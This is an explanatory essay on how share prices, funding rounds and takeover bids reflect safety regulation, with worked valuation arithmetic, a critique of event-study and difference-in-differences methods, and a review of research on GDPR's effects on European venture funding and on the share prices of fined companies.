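# How Capital Markets Price Safety Regulation into AI Company Valuations

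## How a safety rule can change what a company is worth

Safety regulation means binding rules meant to prevent harm from a product or from the use of data. Governments may require testing, disclosure or approval before sale, or may make a company liable for the damage it causes. Makers of medical devices have worked under such rules for decades, but the first rules written for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) came in the 2020s. A new rule changes what a company can expect to earn, and the people who buy its shares, fund it or take it over must estimate by how much. The prices they pay reflect those estimates, but the effect of a rule is hard to isolate because prices move for many other reasons and investors often see a rule coming long before it passes.

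A company's valuation is what investors think it is worth. For a listed company that means its market capitalisation, the share price times the number of shares. For a private company it usually means the value implied by its last funding round.

### Cash flows and the discount rate

In standard finance theory, a company is worth the cash that investors expect it to generate, with each year's amount reduced according to how long they must wait for it and how risky it is:

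V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here V is the value today, CF₁ is the cash expected in the first year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors require to hold the company. If the expected cash is the same every year forever, the sum simplifies to V = CF/r. For example, a company expected to generate $10 billion in cash every year is worth $100 billion if investors require a 10% return.

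A rule can change that figure only by changing the cash flows or the discount rate. Most arguments about regulation concern the cash flows. If testing and paperwork cost our company $500 million every year, its value falls by $5 billion, or 5%, whereas a single bill of $500 million reduces it by only 0.5%. Delay can do more damage than either. If an approval process pushes all the cash flows back by one year, the company is worth $100 billion divided by 1.1, a loss of about $9 billion, even if no rival uses the year to take its customers. A 1% chance each year of a $20 billion liability judgment costs $200 million a year on average, which reduces the company's value by $2 billion.

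A safety rule can also raise a company's cash flows. Approval can open a market, since hospitals and government departments may be unable to buy an uncertified product. Certification can also win the trust of customers who can't test the product themselves. And a fixed compliance cost burdens the smallest firms most. Fifty million dollars a year is 0.5% of profit for a company earning $10 billion, but the whole profit of a newcomer hoping to earn $50 million. If the newcomer stays out of the market, the established company keeps customers it would otherwise have lost, and the benefit may exceed its own compliance cost.

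Uncertainty about a rule can affect both expected cash flows and the discount rate. A 50% chance of a rule that would destroy $10 billion of value lowers the present value of expected cash flows by $5 billion, even if the discount rate stays the same. Companies may also postpone investment until they know what the law will be, so a settled rule, even a fairly strict one, can bring cash flows forward. The discount rate changes only if investors demand a risk premium, which is extra expected return for a risk they cannot diversify away. Investors who own shares in several hundred companies have little reason to demand a premium for a rule that would hurt one of them, but they may demand one for a rule that would hurt much of their portfolio at once.

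Small changes in the discount rate have large effects on a company's value, especially if its profits lie far in the future. Raising r from 10% to 10.5% reduces the value of our $100 billion company to about $95 billion. A company that will earn only $5 billion next year, but whose earnings will grow by 5% a year forever, is also worth $100 billion at a 10% rate. Its value is V = CF₁/(r − g), where g is the growth rate, and the same half-point rise reduces it to about $91 billion.

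### Why theory leaves the sign open

One might hope that economic theory could say which of these channels wins. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a good idea of why it cannot. Tsoy models a supply chain in which one provider of a large language model sells access to several firms that compete with one another, such as travel agencies that run customer service chatbots. The language model lowers each firm's costs but occasionally causes an accident, for instance by giving a customer bad legal advice, and the firm then bears the fines and the loss of reputation. Provider and firms can both pay for extra safety training. A firm's cost per unit of output is

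c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of safety data the firm adds and n the amount the provider supplies. The exponent ρ, below one, reflects that the provider's data suit the firm's product less well than its own. The size of b sets how costly accidents are, β sets how fast training reduces them, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The provider chooses its safety spending first. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, decides how much training to add, and finally decides how much to produce.

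Left alone, the competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry, which Tsoy defines as the provider's profit plus that of all the firms. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so its gain is mostly offset by their losses. Dividing one of Tsoy's expressions by another shows that a firm values a cut in its own costs (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as highly as the industry does, where m is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 to 1 as their products become more alike. For five firms and a γ of one half, the ratio is 2.3. The provider may instead spend too little on safety, because its training benefits every firm but it bargains with each separately and recovers only part of the benefit in fees.

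Suppose a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the firms' products. A minimum below what firms already do changes nothing. A higher one pushes the firms further past the level that is best for industry profit, but it may also lead the provider to spend more, which can raise that profit. Tsoy calls the net effect "ambiguous". The effect is clearer when the minimum applies to the provider's own model. If the firms still do some training themselves, a moderate minimum raises industry profit, while an overly strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

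A safety rule can affect the profits of an AI provider and its customers differently. In the model, the provider has already chosen the spending that maximizes its own profit, so a binding minimum cannot raise that profit, and the gain from a moderate rule goes to the firms that buy access. Such a rule could lower an AI developer's share price and raise its customers' share prices. If the law only shifts part of the existing liability from those firms to the provider, nobody's profit changes, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

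Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement. It also fixes the number of downstream firms and has no discount rate, so it leaves out two of the channels above, the deterrence of new downstream rivals and the risk premium. Adding them would hardly make it more certain whether the effect is positive or negative, which has to be determined from observed prices.

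### Three prices and their faults

The share price is the best available measure because it changes every trading day and anyone can trade on it. But for the companies that train the most capable AI models, share prices have only recently become available. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Before then, researchers who wanted daily prices had to use those of companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft or Alphabet, where a rule on AI models affects only part of the business.

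Private companies are valued in funding rounds, when investors buy newly issued shares at a negotiated price. Rounds may be a year or more apart, so a rule and many other developments can fall between two of them. The headline valuation also overstates what the company is worth. It is usually calculated by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, but recent investors often hold protections that founders and employees lack, such as a right to get their money back first. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) valued each class of share separately for 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. This method could hide a rule's effect entirely. If nervous investors agree to last year's price but insist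 on stronger protections, the company loses value while its headline valuation stays the same. Companies that cannot raise money at all produce no valuation, so the average across companies is also too high.

Anthropic's listing showed how far a negotiated price can be from a market price. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The share price was about a third higher than the offering price, although the company's business had not changed by that much overnight.

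A takeover price is different again, because the buyer pays for control. The acquisition premium is the amount paid above the target's market price before the bid. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) cites a sample of 663 successful American takeovers between 1960 and 1985 in which the target's shareholders gained more than 20% on average beyond the market's movement, while the buyer's shareholders gained about 1%. An unlisted target has no market price, and comparing the bid with the valuation from its last funding round carries over all the faults of that valuation. Part of the announced sum may also be contingent on the company reaching a milestone such as regulatory approval.

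### How an event study works

Where daily prices exist, the usual tool is the event study, which isolates the movement of a share around a piece of news. The researcher begins by fixing the event and the window of days to examine, often the day of the announcement and the day after, in case the news broke once trading had closed. The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using a period before the event; MacKinlay suggests 120 trading days. The relation is a straight line:

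R = α + β·Rₘ + ε

where R is the share's return on a given day, Rₘ is the market's return, α and β are the estimated constants, and ε is whatever the market does not explain. The abnormal return on the event day is the actual return minus the one that the line predicts. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market falls by 1%, the share should fall by 1.2%. If it falls by 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. Summing over the days of the window gives the cumulative abnormal return, which the researcher averages over all affected companies and compares with the shares' ordinary daily noise.

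All of this depends on predicting how the share would have moved without the news. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that errors in the prediction matter little when the window is short and many events fall on effectively random dates. These errors matter a lot in turbulent markets, over windows of months, or when the event's timing depends on the state of the market. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a well-known finding that financial firms with political connections gained when the choice of a new Treasury Secretary became known during the 2008 crisis. Market swings exceeded 6% on several of the days studied. When they replaced the straight-line prediction with a portfolio of unaffected shares that had closely tracked the connected firms beforehand, the effect disappeared.

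Safety laws come close to the conditions under which event studies are unreliable. MacKinlay's teaching example uses 600 earnings announcements over five years, whereas a statute usually provides only a handful of dates, shared by every company it covers. Technology shares are also volatile. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu would treat the result for a single company as only a case study.

### Laws that investors see coming

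Legislatures debate laws for months or years, and share prices adjust as the odds change. Take a company that would be worth $100 billion with no new rule and $90 billion under one. On the eve of the final vote investors put the chance of passage at 80%, so the shares already reflect four fifths of the damage and the company trades at $92 billion. The law passes and the value drops to $90 billion. The observed fall is $2 billion, a fifth of the true effect of $10 billion. In general:

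price change = change in probability × full effect on value

If the vote had failed, the company's value would have jumped by $8 billion. When everyone expects a law to pass, researchers can learn far more from its surprise defeat than from its passage.

To recover the full effect, researchers can divide the price change by one minus the prior probability, the formula used in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011). But the prior probability is often a guess. In our example, a researcher who thought the law had a 50% chance of passing would put its cost at $4 billion, and one who thought it had a 90% chance would put it at $20 billion. Snowberg and colleagues tested the effect of such guesses on the American presidential election of 2004. Using probabilities from a betting market that ran through the night, they estimated that American shares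 were worth 2.1% more under George W. Bush than under John Kerry. They then imagined a researcher without the betting market, who had to choose among nine reasonable windows and three prior probabilities. Only one of the 27 resulting estimates, which ran from −7.5% to 12.8%, was right.

Studies of share prices have struggled to measure the effects of regulation. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined 20 major changes in American regulation since 1887 and found that share prices had "surprisingly little ability to detect the effects", because investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements. One remedy is to add up the price reactions to every stage of a rule's development. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, did this for the American limits on textile workers' exposure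 to cotton dust, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1981. No single stage moved textile shares by a statistically significant amount. Together, the stages gave a best estimate of a 23% fall in the value of cotton firms, but the uncertainty was wide enough to allow for no loss at all. The study found no support for some economists' argument that the standards favoured large cotton firms over small ones.

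### Effects too small to see

Even a completely unexpected rule can have no visible effect on the share price if the company is large enough. Suppose a rule costs a company worth $1 trillion an extra $50 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, that is a loss of $500 million, or 0.05% of the company's value. If the share's unexplained daily movement is typically 2%, the company's value rises or falls by $20 billion on an ordinary day, forty times the loss from the rule.

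MacKinlay calculated how often an event study would detect effects of various sizes given daily noise of 2%, which he regards as close to the best case. If the true effect on one company were 0.5%, ten times the size of our compliance bill, the test would find a statistically significant result 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect. Even a 2% effect on one company would be detected in only 17% of studies. With 20 companies, the chance of detecting a 2% effect rises to 99%, but this assumes that the companies are independent, and companies in one industry reacting to the same law on the same day are not. By the same calculation, a four-in-five chance of detecting a 0.05% effect, the size of our compliance bill, would require about 12,500 independent events.

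Actual daily returns can be much noisier. On 30 October 2026 Nvidia's shares fell by 4.2%, to a market capitalisation of $4.93 trillion, amid worries about spending on AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026). The one-day loss of roughly $216 billion was more than 400 times the $500 million capitalised cost of our imaginary rule. So a flat share price on the day a law passes is very weak evidence that the law is cheap. For a company of this size, an event study using daily prices can detect only something drastic, such as a ban, a long delay or the loss of a major market. The same $500 million would take 10% off the value of a company worth $5 billion, and an event study would have a fair chance of detecting that.

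### Comparing regulated and unregulated groups

Start-ups have no daily share price, so studies of venture funding mostly rely on difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changes in a regulated group after a rule takes effect, then subtract the change over the same period in a group outside the rule. This method needs a rule with a clear start date and a clear boundary between who is covered and who isn't. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply across the European Union in May 2018, has both.

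Suppose start-ups in the regulated region closed 100 funding deals a month before the rule and 96 after it, while those in the comparison region went from 200 to 210. The regulated region fell by 4% and the other grew by 5%, so the estimated effect is a loss of nine percentage points, or nine deals a month. This estimate assumes that without the rule both regions would have changed in the same way, which researchers call parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, but a researcher can check whether the regions moved together in earlier years. The estimate also depends on whether "the same way" means the same percentage or the same number of deals. If the regulated region would have gained ten deals a month, as the comparison region did, rather than 5%, the estimated loss is 14 deals. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu note that when the assumption holds for levels (here, the number of deals),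 it almost never holds for logarithms, which track percentage changes, unless the rule was assigned at random.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the rule, but money crosses borders easily. Suppose four of the ten extra deals in the comparison region came from investors who had turned away from the regulated region. Without those deals, the comparison region would have grown by 3%, and the regulated region's shortfall would be seven deals, not nine. The researcher would have overstated the loss and counted some funding as destroyed when it had only moved.

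## Europe's data protection law and venture funding

The European Union (EU) adopted the GDPR on 14 April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. The law covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from banks to three-person start-ups. It bans no particular use of data outright. As Martin and von Grafenstein explain in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a company may do nearly anything with personal data if it has a legal basis such as consent, states its purpose in advance and collects only what that purpose requires. It must also let people see, correct and delete their data, report breaches, assess serious risks and keep records that prove its compliance.

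The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a start-up with almost no sales, the maximum is therefore €20 million, which would destroy it. Many of the GDPR's duties date from a 1995 directive, but the penalties had been far lower. The GDPR also sets out principles rather than detailed instructions, so founders in 2018 couldn't be sure what regulators would accept. Many start-ups depend on platforms run by Google, Apple and Facebook, which announced their own new terms only in the last weeks before the deadline. Investors therefore had to allow for both the cost of compliance and their uncertainty about how large it would be.

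### Fewer and smaller deals

Three economists at American universities had a first estimate within six months. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, took 21,726 funding rounds between July 2017 and September 2018 from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups and their investors. They counted the deals closed each week in 24 EU countries, the 50 American states and Washington DC, with healthcare and finance in one group and all other technology in another. Their equation for the number of deals amounts to this:

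expected deals = exp(place + industry + week + δX + β·GDPR)

The terms for place, industry and week give each country or state, each industry group and each week its own baseline. X stands for local unemployment, prices, interest rates and economic output, and GDPR equals one for a European country after 25 May 2018 and zero otherwise. So β measures the change in Europe that neither the American trend nor the local economy explains. The estimate of β is −0.194, and since e^−0.194 is 0.824, Europe had 17.6% fewer deals than if it had followed the American trend.

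For the 17,192 deals with complete records, a similar equation for the logarithm of the amount raised gave a β of −0.396. Converted as before, this is a 32.7% fall in the amount raised per deal, since e^−0.396 is 0.673. The paper reports a 39.6% fall, which is the coefficient without the conversion.

The change in the total amount invested is harder to estimate, because a few very large rounds make up much of the total. When Jia and colleagues capped each weekly total at $175 million, the estimated loss was $3.38 million a week for each country and industry group, or about $160 million a week across the 24 countries. Without the cap, the estimate for each group was $13.9 million a week, about four times as much. Even the estimated fall in the number of deals depends somewhat on the method. An ordinary linear regression on the logarithm of one plus the number of deals estimated a 9% fall.

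These numbers were soon cited without their qualifications. ITIF's *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018), a commentary by an American technology policy think tank, put the drop in money invested at more than 50%, roughly the result of combining 18% fewer deals with 39.6% less money per deal. With the corrected figure of 32.7% less per deal, the combined drop is 45%. Both totals measure a shortfall relative to the American trend, not an absolute fall in European funding.

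### A longer study with a larger number

In 2021 the same three economists published a revised study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, in *Marketing Science*. They added a second database, VentureXpert, which covers established venture funds better, and extended the period to cover January 2014 to April 2019. The shortfall in European deals relative to the United States was now 26.1%, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. A comparison with start-ups in the rest of the world gave a similar result. Those start-ups were mainly in Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea, according to Jia, Jin and Wagman's overview of the research, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021).

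The estimate rose from 17.6% in the working paper to 26.1% in the article, probably in part because of the treatment of May 2018. The working paper counted most of that month as "before", although the platforms were already changing their terms and European funding had begun to weaken. Leaving May out raised the working paper's estimate to 22.8%. The baseline also changed. The working paper compared the summer of 2018 with the ten months before it, whereas the article had data from more than two years before the law's adoption. If the article measured the fall from that earlier period, as the economists did in later work, then the 26.1% includes any ground Europe lost between 2016 and 2018. The second database also changed the mix of deals. None of this makes either estimate wrong, but the figure is imprecise, since it rose by about half when the period and the data changed.

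### Which start-ups lost most

As expected, the 2021 article found that the data protection law hurt start-ups that rely on personal data more than those that don't. INFORMS reports that deals fell by 31% for the more data-related companies, 34% at the early stage and 30.3% for companies up to three years old. Deals fell more for companies that sell to consumers than for those that sell to businesses. Consumer companies' deals were already declining after the law's adoption in 2016, while deals for business suppliers held up until May 2018. First funding rounds, which show how many companies get started, fell by 17.8% overall, 22.7% for consumer companies and 12.4% for business suppliers, according to Jia and colleagues.

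The pattern for data and consumer companies is what one would expect if the law was the cause, but the pattern by age is less reliable. In the 2018 working paper, the number of deals fell by 19% for companies up to three years old and by 29.5% for those older than nine, with no significant change for those in between. Wagman similarly said in an interview for AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* that healthcare companies and mature start-ups looking for large late rounds lost the most. The youngest companies may have lost the most deals and the older ones the most money, but the theory that compliance costs fall mainly on newcomers does not predict the drop among companies older than nine or the lack of significant change in the middle group.

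European start-ups that sell privacy and data security products received 50% more investments per month after the law was announced, a larger increase than their American counterparts had. However, there were too few of these start-ups to offset the losses elsewhere.

### Investors near and far

If uncertainty about the law drove investors away, those who knew Europe least should have left first. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2019), in *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*, sorted deals by the home of the lead investor, who usually puts in the most money and does most of the checking. They again compared European start-ups with American ones:

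| Home of the lead investor | Change in number of deals | Change in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | −22.2% | −41.9% |
| Another EU country | −15.8% | −35.8% |
| The start-up's own country | −12.1% | −28.1% |

The losses grow with the distance between investor and company, which may reflect that German investors can judge German enforcement better than Californians can. But Jia and colleagues also mention that local investors may have had worse alternatives. An American fund that lost interest in Berlin startups could invest at home in a growing market.

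In the latest version of this research, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) try to separate the law's effect from that of an American boom. They use a triple difference, which adds a comparison between industries to the one between continents. Suppose deals fall by 20% in data-heavy European industries and by 5% in other European industries, while in America they grow by 10% in data-heavy industries and by 5% in the others. Data-heavy industries then do 15 points worse than the others in Europe and 5 points better in America, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 points. This method cancels out an American boom that lifts all industries equally, but not one confined to American data companies.

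Rounds that had American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer syndicates (groups of investors who fund a round together) and invested alone less often, even after allowing for how active they were in those roles each quarter. Among the rounds that went ahead, the lead investor was closer to the start-up than before. A European start-up that loses an American lead may lose not only money but also the advice, contacts and route to American customers or buyers that a lead investor often supplies.

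The figures that most readers will have seen come from an earlier version, released under the same title in June 2025. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 and found that American-led deals in Europe fell by 20.6% and the money in them by 13.2%. European-led deals fell by 13% and the money in them by 4.5%, but neither fall was significant at the usual 5% level. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that circulated the paper, adds that American investment in Europe fell by about $1.6 billion a year. That estimate is imprecise, since the standard error in the paper implies a range from roughly zero to $3 billion. It also includes the money European partners put into deals with at least one American investor.

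The June version is also internally inconsistent. It reports that the chance of Americans and Europeans investing together in a European start-up rose by "37 percentage points", a figure the NBER summary repeats. But the coefficient behind it, 0.206 in a probit model, cannot raise any probability by more than about eight points. For each American state, the descriptive statistics list 2.45 deals a month with only European investors but 2.01 with at least one European investor, which is impossible. These errors do not overturn the main finding, but they are a good reason to prefer the newer design.

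### Was it the law?

These estimates all compare venture investment in the EU with investment elsewhere, so a gap can result from a change in either. In the interview with AdExchanger, Wagman said that the number of deals fell by about a third in the EU and rose slightly elsewhere. The total amount invested in European companies stayed flat from 2017 to 2018, while the amount invested in American and other companies grew by 50%. The shortfall in deals therefore reflects a decline in Europe, but the shortfall in money reflects growth elsewhere. Attributing the shortfall in money to the GDPR assumes that European funding would otherwise have grown by 50% too. A comparison with the rest of the world can't test that assumption, because that is where the growth occurred.

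The researchers tested whether Europe and America were moving in parallel before the law and found no significant difference in trend. In the working paper, however, the test covered only ten months of data, and the difference for the capped money totals was close to significant, with a p-value of 0.101. The June 2025 version is more convincing because it tests the trends from January 2014 to March 2016, and then estimates separately what happened between the law's adoption and its application. American-led deals in Europe did not fall behind in those two years; the estimate is slightly positive and insignificant.

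The theory does not easily explain that result. Investors in start-ups wait years for their return, and a company funded in early 2017 would spend nearly its whole life under the GDPR. If investors had understood what the law would cost, they should have pulled back in 2016 or 2017 rather than in May 2018. Jia and colleagues argue that nobody knew the cost until enforcement was imminent and the big platforms revealed how they would respond. This is plausible and consistent with the law's vagueness. It also means that the estimates may partly measure the effect of confusion about the law, which a clearer law with the same duties might not have caused.

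The other possibility is that something else hit Europe in mid-2018. All 24 countries came under the law on the same day, so they amount to one event rather than 24 separate experiments. They include Britain, which was still bound by EU law while it negotiated its departure through 2018 and most of 2019. The controls for unemployment, prices, interest rates and output would not capture investors' fear of Brexit. The extra losses among data-related and consumer companies are the best argument against this explanation, because Brexit gave investors no obvious reason to single those companies out.

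Late reporting could also inflate the first estimate. Jia and colleagues compiled the working paper's data on 1 October 2018, a day after the period ended, so any deal that became public later is missing. If small European deals take longer than American ones to reach the database, European venture funding would appear to decline in the final months even if the law had no effect. The 2021 article covered a longer period and found a larger effect, so late reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

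The working paper acknowledges that some of the investment missing from Europe may simply have moved to the United States. The sample has about two American deals for every European one. If Europe started with 100 deals and America with 200, and every deal Europe lost went to America, a loss of 12.5 deals would produce the measured shortfall, because 87.5 divided by 212.5 is 17.6% less than 100 divided by 200. Diversion could therefore reduce the estimated loss from about a sixth to an eighth, but could not eliminate it.

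Wagman acknowledged support from Data Catalyst, a think tank on data policy, in the 2018 working paper, and both he and Jia did so in the 2019 and June 2025 papers. This funding is not evidence of error, and anyone can check the calculations in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* because its replication files are public. But agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be, because Jia, Jin and Wagman wrote all of them, in various combinations, and used the same two databases.

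Martin and von Grafenstein, who work at German research institutes, reviewed the wider literature on the GDPR and innovation. They expected to find modest effects and considered calling their review "Much Ado about Little?" They found serious methodological flaws in several widely discussed papers, but still concluded that the law is on balance doing significant harm to innovation in Europe.

### How long it lasted

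The effect was strongest at the start. In the 2021 article, the fall in deals was larger in the first six months than in the next six. In the June 2025 version, which follows American investors to the end of 2019, the shortfall in their European deals reached 26% during the first ten months and then shrank to about 15%. The shortfall would shrink in this way if part of the problem was uncertainty, which fades as regulators make decisions and lawyers learn what works. Compliance costs do not fade in the same way and may account for some of the remaining shortfall.

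The pandemic makes the law's effect hard to trace after 2019. Wagman told AdExchanger that the pace of investment in the EU halved in late 2019 and 2020 and that America recovered faster, but a comparison across those years reflects European and American responses to Covid-19 at least as much as a privacy law. So there is little basis for treating the early estimates as permanent. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) treats them that way when it claims that European venture investment has fallen by 26% relative to America since the law's enactment. The figure matches the 26.1% shortfall in the 2021 article, which measured the number of deals, not the money invested, and covered less than a year of enforcement. ITIF also cites a cumulative funding gap of $1.21 trillion between 2015 and 2024, but that count starts three years before the law applied, when Europe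 was already far behind America.

### Less funding or lower value

The GDPR studies, which measure deals and dollars, show that investors put less money into European start-ups, but not how much less they thought each one was worth. A start-up that sells a fifth of its shares for $3 million is usually valued at $15 million. Suppose it raises only $2 million, a fall of about the size that the working paper found. Investors may now value it at $10 million and still want a fifth. Or they may still value it at $15 million but take a smaller stake, because the founders need less or the fund wants less exposure to Europe. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what share was sold.

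Europe may also have lost start-ups it could do without. Jia and colleagues say in the working paper that less investment could even be a benefit if it keeps harmful companies from getting started. But a simple weeding-out of weak companies does not fit the evidence well. Weak start-ups usually raise small sums, so losing them should have increased the average deal size, yet it fell. The retreat of American lead investors, who put more into European start-ups than European lead investors did, explains part of the decline. But deals led by investors from the start-up's own country shrank too. Settling the question would require tracking the companies funded before and after 2018 to see how many survived and at what price they were later sold.

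Evidence on what companies produced shows a milder effect than the funding figures do. Martin and von Grafenstein discuss work by ZEW, a German economic research institute, which used surveys of German companies up to 2020. It found no fall in total innovation, but sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales from products new only to the company rose by 1.8%. ZEW's researchers suggest that reorganising data helped companies improve existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of these improvements were changes made to comply with the law, which no customer would pay extra for. If they are right, the statistics count part of the compliance cost as innovation.

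The evidence on AI comes mostly from what companies report. In surveys by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, the share of companies saying that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI rose from 34% in 2022/2023 to 52% in 2024. ZEW's 2024 figure for German information-economy firms was only 24%. Around half of the companies that complained to Bitkom said the law made it harder to train models with enough data, but 44% also said it gave them legal certainty. One study in the review found that large American financial companies adopted AI more easily after the GDPR had forced them to put their data in order. Unlike those companies, a start-up seeking its first million often cannot afford that work.

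## Privacy penalties and the value of listed companies

The share prices of listed companies measure value more directly than funding data do. A new privacy rule can move the share price of any company that handles personal data, including those that obey the rule, while a fine can move the share price of the company that broke it. Shares may fall after a fine because of the money, because customers leave, or because investors now think less of the company's management, so the fall does not reliably show what the rule costs a company that complies.

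### Fines under the GDPR

Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, studied 25 fines that European regulators announced in 2019 against 21 listed groups or their subsidiaries. With the usual 120 trading days as a baseline, they compared ten event windows. Five of them give the pattern:

| Window, from the day of the fine | Average cumulative abnormal return | Cases with a negative return |
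|---|---|---|
| To day 1 | −0.64% | 72% |
| To day 3 | −0.96% | 76% |
| To day 5 | −0.61% | 56% |
| To day 10 | +0.20% | 48% |
| To day 20 | +0.11% | 40% |

The loss of almost 1% by day 3 is statistically significant, but it is the largest of the ten results, and the researchers chose that window for closer analysis after seeing them all. The shares seem to have recovered by day 10, but estimates are less certain for longer windows. The ten-day range is about −1.3% to +1.7%, so the loss may have lasted.

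Ford and colleagues estimate that the average company lost €1.2 billion in market value after an average fine of about €17 million. They also report that the loss was on average almost 29,000 times the fine, but that ratio comes mostly from tiny fines. BNP Paribas, a French bank, was fined €2,000, and its value fell by €935 million over the four days. The fine does not explain that loss, because a share can easily do 1.5% worse than predicted in an ordinary week.

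Dividing the average loss by the average fine gives a ratio of 70, and even this is too high. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for about two thirds of the total loss. The calculation applies returns from 2019 to market values from February 2021, when Alphabet was worth far more, and it counts the gains of five companies as losses. If Alphabet is excluded and gains are counted as gains, the average loss is about €370 million, or 24 times the average fine.

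Larger fines did not lead to larger losses. Spanish and Romanian regulators issued 15 of the 25 fines, worth only €608,000 in total, and the shares fell by about 1.1% on average. The two British penalties, against British Airways and the hotel company Marriott, made up three quarters of the total value of the fines, but the shares fell by 0.45% on average. Ford and colleagues suggest that frequent fines worry investors more than big ones. With so few cases, chance is at least as good an explanation.

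Both British penalties were later reduced, British Airways' from about £190 million to £20 million and Marriott's from £99.2 million to £18.4 million. If the original announcements had hurt the shares, the reductions should have helped them. Shares in British Airways' owner rose 9% more than predicted over four days, but Marriott's did 1.9% worse than predicted, and neither result was statistically significant in the turbulent markets of October 2020.

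### Fines for "unethical AI"

Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, examined 31 fines of at least €450,000 from 2020 to 2022. They describe the offences as violations of AI ethics, but all 31 were GDPR fines, and some had little to do with AI. British Airways, for example, was fined for failing to protect customers' data from hackers.

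Using a window of five trading days on either side of each fine, they found a significant loss in only three cases: 8.9% for Google, 10.8% for the credit agency Equifax and 13.4% for Amazon. They conclude that shareholders treat a fine as a price worth paying. But MacKinlay's calculations show that testing one company at a time would miss most losses of ordinary size. Their 31 estimates average a loss of 2.1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero but does not show that investors were indifferent.

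The individual estimates are also doubtful. Google's window falls in the stock market crash of March 2020. The study dates Amazon's €746 million fine to 11 February 2022, although Luxembourg's regulator imposed it in July 2021. It seems to have swapped that fine with a €2 million fine against Amazon's Spanish delivery business. Amazon's shares also rose by more than 13% on 4 February 2022, the first day of the window, which makes the study's estimate of a 13.4% loss hard to believe. The study also seems to have swapped the dates of two fines against Meta's companies. Errors like these make its finding that the size of a fine did not affect the share price unreliable.

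### Why Facebook's shares rose

A company's share price can rise on news of a large penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating whether Facebook had broken a 2011 agreement with it, after data on 87 million users reached Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. In April 2019 Facebook set aside $3 billion and warned that the penalty could reach $5 billion, according to Quartz's *The US government slapped Facebook with a $5 billion fine*. On 12 July, *Facebook $5 Billion U.S. Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC* (McLaughlin and Stoller, 2019) reported that the commissioners had voted three to two for a settlement of about $5 billion. Facebook's shares rose by 1.8%, according to The Japan Times (2019). The company was worth about $580 billion, so the rise added roughly $10 billion, twice the fine.

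Facebook's share price already reflected the penalty investors expected. Suppose they thought there was an 80% chance of a $5 billion fine and a 20% chance of a $30 billion one. The expected cost was $10 billion, so news that the fine was only $5 billion should have raised the company's value by $5 billion. Investors had reason to fear a much larger fine, because the FTC had originally considered penalties in the tens of billions, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC* (2019).

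This explanation accounts for the whole $10 billion rise only if investors saw a 40% chance of the $30 billion fine, which seems high given Facebook's own warning. They may also have feared strict limits on Facebook's use of data or a longer investigation. Daniel Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, spoke of "lingering worries that the fine might not be approved" in SlashGear's *FTC Fines Facebook $5b, Stock Bolts Upward* (2019). Or the rise may have been mostly chance, since large technology shares often move 2% in a day.

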